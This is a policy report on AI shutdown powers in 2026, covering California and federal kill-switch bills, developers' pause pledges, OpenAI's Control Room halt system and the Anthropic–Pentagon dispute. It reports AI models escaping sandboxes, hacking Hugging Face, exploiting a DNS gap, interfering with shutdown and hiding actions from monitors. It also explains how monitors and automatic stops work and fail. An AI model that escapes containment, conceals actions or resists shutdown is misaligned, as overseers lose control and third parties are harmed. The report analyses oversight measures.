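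California's recommendations, published three weeks later, partly answer this criticism. A tested shutdown mechanism inside the company would not rely on cutting grid power, so backup generators would not defeat it. It would also stop copies in several data centres at once if the developer controlled them all. It would not stop a copy that had escaped to unknown servers, and Californian officials would probably need help from other authorities to seize machines outside the state.

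A successful shutdown can also do harm, because hospitals, banks and software companies may depend on the same model and would all lose it at once. Bureau of AI, a risk-management publication, warns that a shutdown order is only "a paper control" if nobody has mapped its effects on dependent systems. It advises companies to record how each important system can be disabled, how long this takes and what else would stop working, and then to practise shutting it down.

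Parag Amin, a lawyer who spoke to Newsweek, compared a kill switch to the fire extinguishers that businesses must have. The comparison fits the duty to install a kill switch but not the effects of using one, which could cut off thousands of other businesses. A sprinkler system that soaks the whole building might be a closer comparison. The planned layers of intervention should reduce this problem by letting officials start with milder measures than a complete shutdown. A new bill could also go further than SB 1047 did on critical infrastructure by requiring a safe state for the most important customers.

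Bureau of AI also objects that "emergency" is a matter of judgement and that the proposal doesn't specify what evidence would prove one. A precise trigger might miss a danger that nobody foresaw, but a vague one could let an official shut down a company's product on a hunch. Legislators could keep the broad standard and require a judge to review each order within a day or two.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

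Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted it passed within 30 days, before he left office. But legislators could not introduce new bills until 7 December, and the state constitution normally bars them from acting on a bill until the 31st day after its introduction. A bill introduced on the first day would normally have to wait until 7 January, three days after the next governor takes office. A house can waive this rule if three-quarters of its members agree.

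Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law". Anthropic welcomed the report for advancing the discussion of independent evaluation and other issues.

Lawmakers introduced a package of AI bills on 7 December. It includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Requiring a plan is closer to the proposed containment protocols than to a kill switch controlled by the state.

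State senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act would give the Office of Emergency Services new powers, mainly over research. The bill would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving companies can use for self-improving AI, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The office would adjust the limits every three months. It could also delay a company's internal use of a new model and restrict the use of AI to automate research, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026). These powers could keep a dangerous model from coming into use, but they would not let the office switch off one that the public or the armed forces already had.

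Senator Jerry McNerney introduced the proposed moratorium and a measure that would put AI development under continuous human oversight by outside evaluators. Attorney General Rob Bonta, who sued OpenAI in November over the loss of control of its models, supports Becker's bill. As of 8 December, the bills had only begun to move through the legislature, so California still had no law requiring frontier models to have an off switch.

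## The federal AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the US Department of Homeland Security order a company to switch off an AI model, a power much like the one California's governor later sought for the state. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face hack. The bill has no military exclusion, so an order could cover a model that the Pentagon was using.

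### Which companies it covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) defines a "covered technology" as an AI system developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company has duties under the bill if it meets three conditions:

- it operates such a system, or a larger product that incorporates one;
- it offers the system to third parties through a hosted service, a programming interface or a similar mechanism;
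- it and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

California's SB 53 also has a $500 million threshold, but it counts all of a company's revenue. The federal bill counts only revenue from the AI itself, so a rich company that entered the market this year would have no duties until next year at the earliest. An established developer probably couldn't avoid the duties by releasing a new model, because once it qualifies through its older models, the duties apply to any covered technology "of such covered entity". A developer that only publishes its models' weights might have no duties, since a download isn't really a hosted service.

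The Department of Homeland Security, acting through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), would have to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. It would have to weigh the burden on small businesses, how developers release their models' weights, and the need to cover companies that could advance AI in national security. CISA could use that last factor to cover smaller defence firms.

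### What a company must be able to do

Homeland Security would also have 90 days to write rules requiring each covered company to be able to:

- stop inference;
- end users' access;
- suspend an account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk of a serious incident, a violation of law or a breach of the company's terms of service;
- shut the technology down.

The list omits ending a training run, which SB 1047 included in a "full shutdown." The bill doesn't define "shut down" or explain how it differs from stopping inference. It also doesn't limit the duty to copies the developer controls, as SB 1047 eventually did. Homeland Security could add that limit in its rules. Without it, a company that licenses its weights to customers might have to build a remote off switch into every copy.

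The department must consider a graduated set of responses when it writes the rules. A company might slow the model down, restrict its users or computing power, disable one capability, suspend the model, or shut it down. It might also move an operation that depends on the model to a backup system or an earlier version, which is the closest the bill comes to a safe state. A hospital with a faulty scheduling model could go back to last month's version, provided that version didn't have the same fault. The department must also consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, but the bill doesn't require it to include any of these measures in the final rules.

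A company that lacked the required capabilities could face a fine of up to $2 million a day even if nobody came to harm, whereas SB 1047 would have allowed a fine only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety. But the federal bill excuses a minor violation or a "technical defect" that the company corrects within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, that could excuse a company whose off switch failed in an emergency, as long as the company repaired it within that time.

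### An emergency order from start to finish

Homeland Security can issue an emergency order only after a "covered incident" has occurred. California's proposed trigger is an imminent danger, so the state could act earlier. Four kinds of event qualify under the federal bill:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the technology down;
- conduct by the technology that its developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
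- concealment by the technology of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, in which the technology pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that orders stock for several supermarket chains, and its engineers discover that the agent has been hiding some orders from the software that monitors it. This is a covered incident because the agent concealed an action from a monitoring mechanism, even though it has hurt nobody.

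| Stage | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The company reports the incident to Homeland Security | 15 days after learning of it |
| Decision | The Homeland Security secretary consults the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, then determines that a covered incident has occurred | None |
| Order | The secretary orders action proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident | None |
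| Compliance | The company preserves the model's weights and operating data, notifies users where practicable, and confirms that it has carried out the order | As soon as practicable |
| Audit | The department verifies compliance through an inspection or other forensic review | None |
| Reconsideration | The company can ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force | 48 hours to ask; five days for the secretary to answer |
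| Court review | The company can petition the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit | 60 days after the order |

A proportionate order might stop the supermarket agent from making large purchases while the chains went back to an earlier version. A full shutdown would be easier to justify if the engineers couldn't work out what the agent was hiding. Preserving the weights lets investigators study the failure and lets the company restart the model if it wins its appeal.

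A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day, after notice and the opportunity for a hearing. For a company that barely met the revenue threshold, each day of disobedience could cost about two weeks' revenue from the technology. The maximum doesn't rise with revenue, so it would worry the largest developers much less.

A model could stay offline for a week before the secretary answers an appeal, and if the secretary never answers, the appeal fails. Some unfairness is hard to avoid, because suspending an order during an appeal would defeat the order's purpose. An expiry date for orders would help, but the bill doesn't set one. The bill requires a report to Congress on every order but sets no deadline for the report.

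The department would have no switch of its own, so the bill would rely on the cooperation of profit-driven companies, as DW points out. An order would reach only companies that the bill covers. Colgan and colleagues describe a case in which this could make an order ineffective. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, fine-tunes it for commercial cyber operations and runs it as an agent in a rented part of a data centre. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations and feeds the firm false logs. The firm might earn too little for the bill to apply, and the model's original developer has no control over the agent or its machines. The data centre's owner controls the building but has no duty under the bill.

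### Whether the Hugging Face hack would count

Hugging Face reported in July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. About a week later, on 21 July, OpenAI announced that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one not yet released, had together caused the breach, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*.

OpenAI had been measuring its models' hacking skills with an evaluation that prompted them to pursue "advanced exploitation using complex attack paths", according to the company, as quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. The models escaped their sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software. During the attack, they used exposed logins to enter at least four publicly available services, and they operated unchecked on the internet for four days, according to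 Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026).

The sponsors present their bill as a response to this incident, but the exemption for structured testing may exclude the incident. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concludes that an identical event would not appear to trigger the emergency power. One could reasonably disagree, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and the agent was no longer in one when it reached Hugging Face's servers. But the exemption also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define, and OpenAI could argue that its evaluation was still running.

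Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises another doubt, since the bill covers systems offered to third parties and one of the models was unreleased. This doubt seems less serious because the third-party condition determines which companies have duties, and OpenAI would meet it through the models it already sells.

Without the testing exemption, the hack would probably count as a loss of control. OpenAI had asked the system to exploit vulnerabilities, but presumably not on a third party's servers, and the bill lists a system altering its safety restrictions without permission as an example of lost control. Congress could settle this by exempting only behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

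Even then, an order might have come too late. If the agent was loose for four days, OpenAI may have lacked a way to detect the incident more than a way to shut the agent down. The bill requires a shutdown mechanism but doesn't require a system for detecting incidents, and its 15-day reporting period starts only when the company learns of the incident.

The bill would also have given Homeland Security no clear authority in the other case its sponsors cite to justify it, the Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic's models. Anthropic told Roll Call that the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had not resisted a shutdown, hidden anything from its monitors or caused deaths. Homeland Security could argue that a model with broken safeguards pursues goals its developer never intended, but the researchers' work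 might count as structured testing.

### Models used by the armed forces

The bill would not cover a model that the Pentagon trained and kept for its own use, however much it cost to train, because the Pentagon would not be offering it to third parties or earning revenue from it. Most weapons would also fall below the bill's computing threshold, as they would have under SB 1047.

The Act could, however, affect a commercial model that the Pentagon rents. Suppose the Army uses one to plan supply convoys, and the same model hides its actions from a bank's monitoring software. Homeland Security could order the developer to stop inference for everybody, including the Army. The homeland security secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but not the defence secretary. Only the developer could appeal, so the Army would have to persuade it to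 do so or go to the White House, since in practice the president could settle a dispute between the two departments. An allied army that rented the same model would have to rely on diplomacy.

The bill doesn't address whether a company could carry out such an order on a classified network.

Defence contractors could have duties too. A firm that built a decision-support system on another company's frontier model would be covered if it earned $500 million from the technology and offered it to others. But the bill exempts anyone who supplies a system for "personal, academic, or non-commercial utilization only". A contractor that sold only to armed forces could argue that military use is non-commercial. If Homeland Security agreed, the exemption would in effect be a military exclusion for such contractors, but not for companies that also served businesses.

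The casualty trigger depends on whether the deaths were intended. If the Air Force uses a model to choose a target and the strike kills 30 enemy soldiers as planned, the trigger does not apply. If the model mistakes a bus for a troop carrier and 12 passengers die, the deaths could make the strike a covered incident. The Air Force might argue that an officer's approval of the target, rather than the model's conduct, caused the deaths. That defence would be much weaker if an autonomous weapon chose the bus without human approval.

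The wording is less clear when the developer and the armed forces intend different things. The bill covers conduct unintended by "a developer or operator", so a developer whose terms prohibit lethal uses could say it never intended the deaths of the 30 soldiers. On that reading, a successful strike could count as a covered incident. Congress probably didn't intend that reading, and a court might well reject it, but an exclusion for lawful federal activity like the one in SB 53 would remove the doubt.

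Enemy action could also be a covered incident, because the bill covers interference with a lawful shutdown instruction and does not require the AI itself to interfere. If an enemy jammed the command to stop a drone that ran on a covered model, the jamming would arguably qualify. Switching the model off for every other user would be a poor response, and the proportionality requirement ought to rule it out.

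### The case for and against a government switch

Supporters point out that no law requires the developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters supported such a requirement. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, compares the bill to brakes, which let people drive faster because they can stop. He expects developers that can shut down their agents to win customers in riskier markets.

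The better argument for the bill is that the government already shuts models down, under fewer rules than the bill would set. After the June order, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent framework for using it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). In Lawfare, he explains that the Commerce Department most likely relied on export regulations, which treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The department can impose a licence requirement on a company immediately, by letter. The Kill Switch Act would at least define a trigger, provide an appeal and inform Congress. But it would leave the export power in place, so an administration could still bypass the new procedure by imposing a licence requirement.

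CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion piece, calls the required switch a backdoor that attackers will try to use. The Clipper Chip was a 1993 National Security Agency encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers found a serious flaw the next year. The piece concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because the chip threatened the secrecy of messages, while a kill switch threatens the availability of a service.

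This objection is weak for models that run on the developer's own servers, because developers can already switch those off, as Anthropic did in June 2026, so the bill would add little new danger. The objection is much stronger for copies on customers' machines, where a remote switch would give attackers a new way to gain access. An enemy that gained control of the switch for a military system could disable the system during a battle.

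CyberScoop also expects foreign governments to avoid American AI that Washington can turn off. These governments were worried before the bill appeared. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked US diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" in American technology, according to a Reuters report cited in Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The bill might reassure some of them by limiting when a shutdown order is lawful, but they would have no right to challenge an order.

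*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026), published by Lawfare in October, criticizes kill-switch proposals more broadly. It argues that it remains dangerously unclear who would use the switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. The Kill Switch Act gives the decision to the secretary, but it only partly settles what would be shut off, because it does not define "shut down". It is weakest on when a shutdown would be justified. A loss of control requires an unintended goal but no harm, so a chatbot that set out to flatter its users instead of informing them could technically qualify.

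Even with a clear trigger, officials would still have to decide how to respond. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) advises policymakers to work out where an incident comes from, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, and who controls that intervention. If a criminal misuses a commercial model, blocking their account might be enough. An agent that has escaped without its developer's knowledge may require several broader measures at once. The bill's graduated responses suit the misuse case well, but an escaped agent may be running on machines whose owners the bill gives the secretary no power to command.

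### Where the bill stood in December 2026

On 16 September, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to pass a separate kill-switch bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. The bill would have required AI companies to build an emergency off button for superintelligent models. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked the request, arguing that Congress could kill innovation if it rushed to act before understanding the technology, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi* (2026). His objection is little evidence of how a full vote would have gone. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators had said beforehand that they expected none of the chamber's main AI bills to advance.

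At the end of November, the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it in the session's last weeks and called it "a common sense idea". It was competing with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on overseeing frontier AI. As introduced, that bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as outside audits and incident reporting. The Kill Switch Act does not pre-empt state shutdown laws, so California could keep its own shutdown requirement.

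Saxena (2026) reports in *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch* that Lieu was also preparing a wider bill on AI testing, safety and disclosure, with federal standards that states could strengthen. House Democrats had elected him chair of their caucus in November, and they take control of the House when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Bills not passed by then expire, so Lieu would have to reintroduce the Kill Switch Act.

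## What AI developers have promised about pausing and shutting down their models

AI companies promised to hold back dangerous models before California or Congress took up the subject. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy on when it would pause, and in May 2024, sixteen companies made a joint pledge. Most of these promises cover a company's own decisions about training and releasing a model. They deal much less with shutting down a model that customers already use, and hardly at all with military customers.

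### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a joint pledge by AI companies, came out of an international AI summit in Seoul. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI agreed to it, as did companies from Canada, France, South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) required each company to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable. Each company also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could keep the risks below those thresholds.

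CNBC's headline that day said that tech giants had pledged safety commitments, including a "kill switch". The commitment concerns whether to build or release a model, so the phrase fits only in the sense that a company would stop work on a dangerous one. It does not require a company to be able to stop inference, and it sets no time limit for doing so. A company could keep the pledge in full without being able to switch off a copy on a customer's machines.

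The text calls for companies to assess risks throughout a model's life, which is the closest it comes to covering released models. It does not call for withdrawing a model if the company discovers an intolerable risk after release, though the company could hardly keep offering it in good conscience.

Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said the commitments would ensure "transparency and accountability", according to The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024), but they provide little accountability. They are voluntary, and each company chooses its own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate". A company can also change its approach later if it publicly explains why.

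The commitments do not mention armed forces. They describe governments as advisers on thresholds and as recipients of information too sensitive to publish, but never as customers whose own use of a model might be risky. They cover only highly capable general-purpose models, so they would apply to a frontier model that an army rents but not to most weapons software, which SB 1047 would not have covered either.

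### How four companies' policies compare

The Seoul commitments left the details to each company's own safety framework. The table compares four of them.

| Company and policy | What leads to a pause | Who decides | Models already in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026 version) | Leaders see a significant risk of catastrophe and believe that Anthropic leads the field | Anthropic's leadership | Regular public risk reports |
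| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) and Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Unacceptable risk blocks release; "Critical" capability without matching safeguards halts development | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Monitoring, and action to contain incidents |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) | A model nears a dangerous capability and the available safeguards may not be enough; a pause is one option | Internal governance councils | Updates to the safety assessment and safeguards |
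| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (February 2026) | A risk that Microsoft cannot sufficiently reduce | Executive officers or their delegates approve releases | Screening at least every six months, and incident response |

Anthropic's policy has changed the most. In the original version, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind. The 2025 version also covered models in use. If Anthropic could not adequately protect a dangerous model, even with temporary measures, it would withdraw the model and offer a less capable one. If it could not secure the weights against theft, it would delete them, which goes further than SB 1047's full shutdown.

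In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to unilaterally stop training, TIME reported in *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). The new version of the pledge turned many of the old requirements into recommendations for the whole industry. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training while competitors raced ahead.

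Kaplan has a point, because a pause by the most careful developer could let a less careful one take the lead. But the replacement is hard to enforce. Whether Anthropic leads the field is a matter of opinion when several companies' best models are about equally capable, and a developer that believed it was slightly behind would never have to stop. If every company adopted the same condition, it would bind at most one of them at any time.

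In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first say so publicly and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind also loosened its wording. In 2024 it said it would put a model on hold or add other precautions if its safeguards were not ready, but the 2025 versions say only that its response may include a hold. The September 2025 version widened the framework to address models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down.

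Microsoft makes the firmest promise of the four. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) commits the company to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, until it has adequate safeguards. Staff screen the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities during training, after training and before release. The company then classifies any model that shows warning signs as a low, medium, high or critical risk, and may release it only if the risk is low or medium with safeguards in place.

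The February 2026 update added loss of control to the capabilities that Microsoft tracks, including when people can no longer reliably shut down a model. The framework has detailed criteria for models that help make biological weapons, but it has no risk levels for loss of control yet because Microsoft is still researching how to test for it. Microsoft could still invoke the general pause clause, but its executives would have to decide without a threshold.

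### Which promises the law can enforce

SB 53 gives some of these voluntary promises legal force in California. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the company's framework under that law. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable. The framework is less direct about training, stating only that the company may approve continued development when the risks are acceptable.

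OpenAI's stronger promise to halt development is in its Preparedness Framework, which the company says includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). California could therefore probably penalise OpenAI for releasing a model in breach of the newer document, but might have more trouble penalising it for continuing to train one. Dividing promises this way could limit a company's legal exposure, whether or not OpenAI intended this.

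OpenAI's newer framework defines loss of control much as Microsoft's does, and it sorts models into three tiers by how well they can act alone and evade monitoring. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. OpenAI also records the conditions under which its reasons for accepting a model's risks might no longer hold. That would be a natural place to specify when to withdraw a model from use, but the framework does not do so.

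### Microsoft's draft code for its models

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which sets rules for the models themselves. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

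Some models have interfered with shutdown instructions in tests, so training models to accept shutdown is worthwhile even if the company also has an external switch. Training also has an advantage for military systems, because a model delivered to a classified network keeps whatever disposition the developer trained into its weights, even though the developer's servers stay behind. But anyone who can fine-tune the weights may be able to weaken that disposition, and Microsoft would have no easy way to find out.

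### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI has paused its models more publicly than the other three developers. Its first pause followed the Hugging Face incident in July. The company immediately stopped its frontier models in research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed each job before letting it resume. On 7 August it concluded that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, the highest in the Preparedness Framework.

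The August announcement revealed the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, but OpenAI let some Astra training and testing continue under stricter security. A significant number of other jobs waited to move to safer systems, and OpenAI gave safety research priority in the move. This was a sensible way to pause, because engineers need a running model to test their safeguards. It also makes the promise to "halt" development harder to check, since only the company knows which jobs it considers safe enough to continue.

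OpenAI extended its monitoring at the same time. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated systems to investigate. The company estimated that this adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power the monitored work uses. A large developer can supply that extra computing power more easily than a military unit running a model on limited hardware in the field.

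On 20 September, an OpenAI agent escaped containment while working on a search task with an offline copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, which translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to contact a public chatbot. The new monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

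If OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious breaches applied to this alert, the run lasted about five times as long as it should have. Detection worked well, unlike in July, when the agents had operated unchecked for days. The weak point was stopping the job once the problem was known.

OpenAI ended the affected run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. OpenAI said it would keep the pause until it had confirmed the repair and attacked the system again to look for other gaps. It lifted the pause on 1 October.

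OpenAI will not resume the affected run. It planned to start a new one with more alignment training, even though the old run had already penalised such escapes, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). The pause did not affect ChatGPT or the service OpenAI sells to other software companies, according to the same report. OpenAI lost research time, and presumably some money, but did not have to cut off any paying customers.

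Anthropic also slowed some work, despite having dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. After reviewing more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs, it disclosed three cases in which its models had escaped a test environment. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic then moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, froze the configuration of some training environments and suspended non-essential training. A company can evidently pause without a formal pledge, but outsiders then have no standard for judging whether it paused soon enough.

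OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published three days after announcing its September pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. This would shift the burden of proof to those who want to continue a run, which today usually goes on until somebody finds a reason to stop it.

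Companies could also pause together, which would address Kaplan's worry about competitors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed the idea. TechSpot reports that their agreement has helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. A government or an international body could set common rules with less legal risk, and OpenAI has promised to advocate for international standards on when development should slow or stop.

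### How the 35-second halt works

The system that can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds is called Control Room. It keeps track of every job in OpenAI's research infrastructure that runs a model, including training, testing and data processing. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes the steps:

1. A monitoring model inspects the reasoning and actions of the model at work. If it finds a problem, it alerts staff or pauses the job itself, depending on the risk.
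2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identity number to Control Room, which marks the job as terminated.
3. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses.

The delay occurs because the software stores recent permissions for a short time instead of checking them each time. OpenAI is trying to make the halt immediate. Control Room is also designed to fail closed. If it breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the system is working again, so an agent could not keep itself running by disabling Control Room.

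In November 2026 OpenAI also announced that it would train frontier models without an internet connection, one of several safeguards in its *Managing frontier AI risk*. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the system should stop the job automatically, 日本時事新聞 reports. An automatic stop failed in September, so reliability matters more than whether the stop takes 35 seconds or ten.

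Control Room is good evidence that a developer can build a fast, central stop for its own computers. This was comparatively easy because OpenAI controls the model, the software that runs it and the permission system. Its research jobs are also simple to stop safely, since a training run can usually wait a week without hurting anybody, unlike a hospital's scheduling system or a convoy planner.

The 35 seconds also cover only the model's output, not any program an agent has already started on another machine. OpenAI says its public services use a more centralised design with their own emergency procedures, but it has not given a comparable time for them. Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June remains the better test of switching off a public service, although it followed a government order rather than the company's own policy.

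The design would not transfer easily to a classified network. Such a network could not connect to OpenAI's Control Room, so a model designed to fail closed would not run. The government would need its own control room inside the network, and government staff would then decide what to stop. Failing closed is also a questionable choice for some military systems. If an air-defence crew relied on the model, an enemy could disable it by attacking the permission system.

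### What the policies mean for military customers

None of the four policies contains a military exclusion like the one in the EU AI Act. They mostly treat dangerous capabilities the same way for every customer and leave rules about military use to other documents.

Microsoft's framework does not mention military customers. The threats to national security it is meant to prevent seem to be attacks by criminals or hostile states, not mistakes by a friendly army. Microsoft intends its response to incidents to comply with "existing law and contractual agreements", so a contract that guaranteed a defence ministry uninterrupted service might limit what the company could do in an emergency.

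OpenAI's newer framework may partly exclude US military use, because it adopts SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which leaves out lawful activity of the federal government. But the framework also adopts the EU's concept of systemic risk, which could still cover American military use. In January 2024, OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" from its usage policies but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons.

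Anthropic has made separate models for national security customers, called Claude Gov, since June 2025. The company said these models went through the same safety testing as its others, although they refuse less often when handling classified material. Anthropic also allows some government agencies exceptions to its usage policy, but the remaining restrictions led to its conflict with the Pentagon in 2026. In February 2025, by contrast, Google revised its published principles to drop a promise not to build AI for weapons. Its Frontier Safety Framework has no special rule for armed forces.

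Usage restrictions, which limit what a customer may do, work as stop provisions only if the company can see a violation and end the service. Microsoft did this in September 2025, when it disabled certain cloud storage and AI subscriptions belonging to Israel's defence ministry, according to SendTech Times' *Microsoft Human Rights Review Puts Cloud and AI Contracts Under Pre-Contract Scrutiny*. It acted because of how the Israeli military had used its technology during the war in Gaza, not because a model had malfunctioned. Microsoft could disable the services because they ran on its own cloud. If they had run on the ministry's servers, the company would probably have had to ask the ministry to stop.

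Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the newest joint pledge, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November 2026. Google and the United States did not sign. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). But the pledge sets no common risk limits, so the signatories have not agreed on when they would have to pause a model or withdraw it from any customer, military or civilian.

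## The Anthropic and Pentagon dispute: who can shut down a model on a classified network

In February 2026, the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, disagreed with Anthropic over what the military could do with the company's Claude models. Officials also feared that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and Anthropic replied that it could do neither. Both sides took the dispute to court, where they submitted detailed evidence about who controls a commercial model once it runs on a classified network.

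### The contract and its two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The most detailed public record of what followed is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, issued by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on 27 August 2026. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, the versions of Claude for national security customers, in March 2025, three months before Anthropic announced them. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

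Anthropic's terms for the military were already looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. The company also thought that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address.

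In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to the department's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all the department's AI contracts.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, found the limits absurd. *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026), a sympathetic blog post, transcribes a podcast interview in which Michael recalls asking Anthropic about a Chinese hypersonic missile that left two minutes to respond. By his account, Anthropic told him to call the company. He adds that Anthropic later denied this.

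Michael gave the court a plainer account, saying that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to phone in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the limits. That would be a very bad rule for missile defence, but only the contract would enforce it. If a crew ignored the rule, they would break the agreement, but Claude would keep running.

### The ultimatum and the designations

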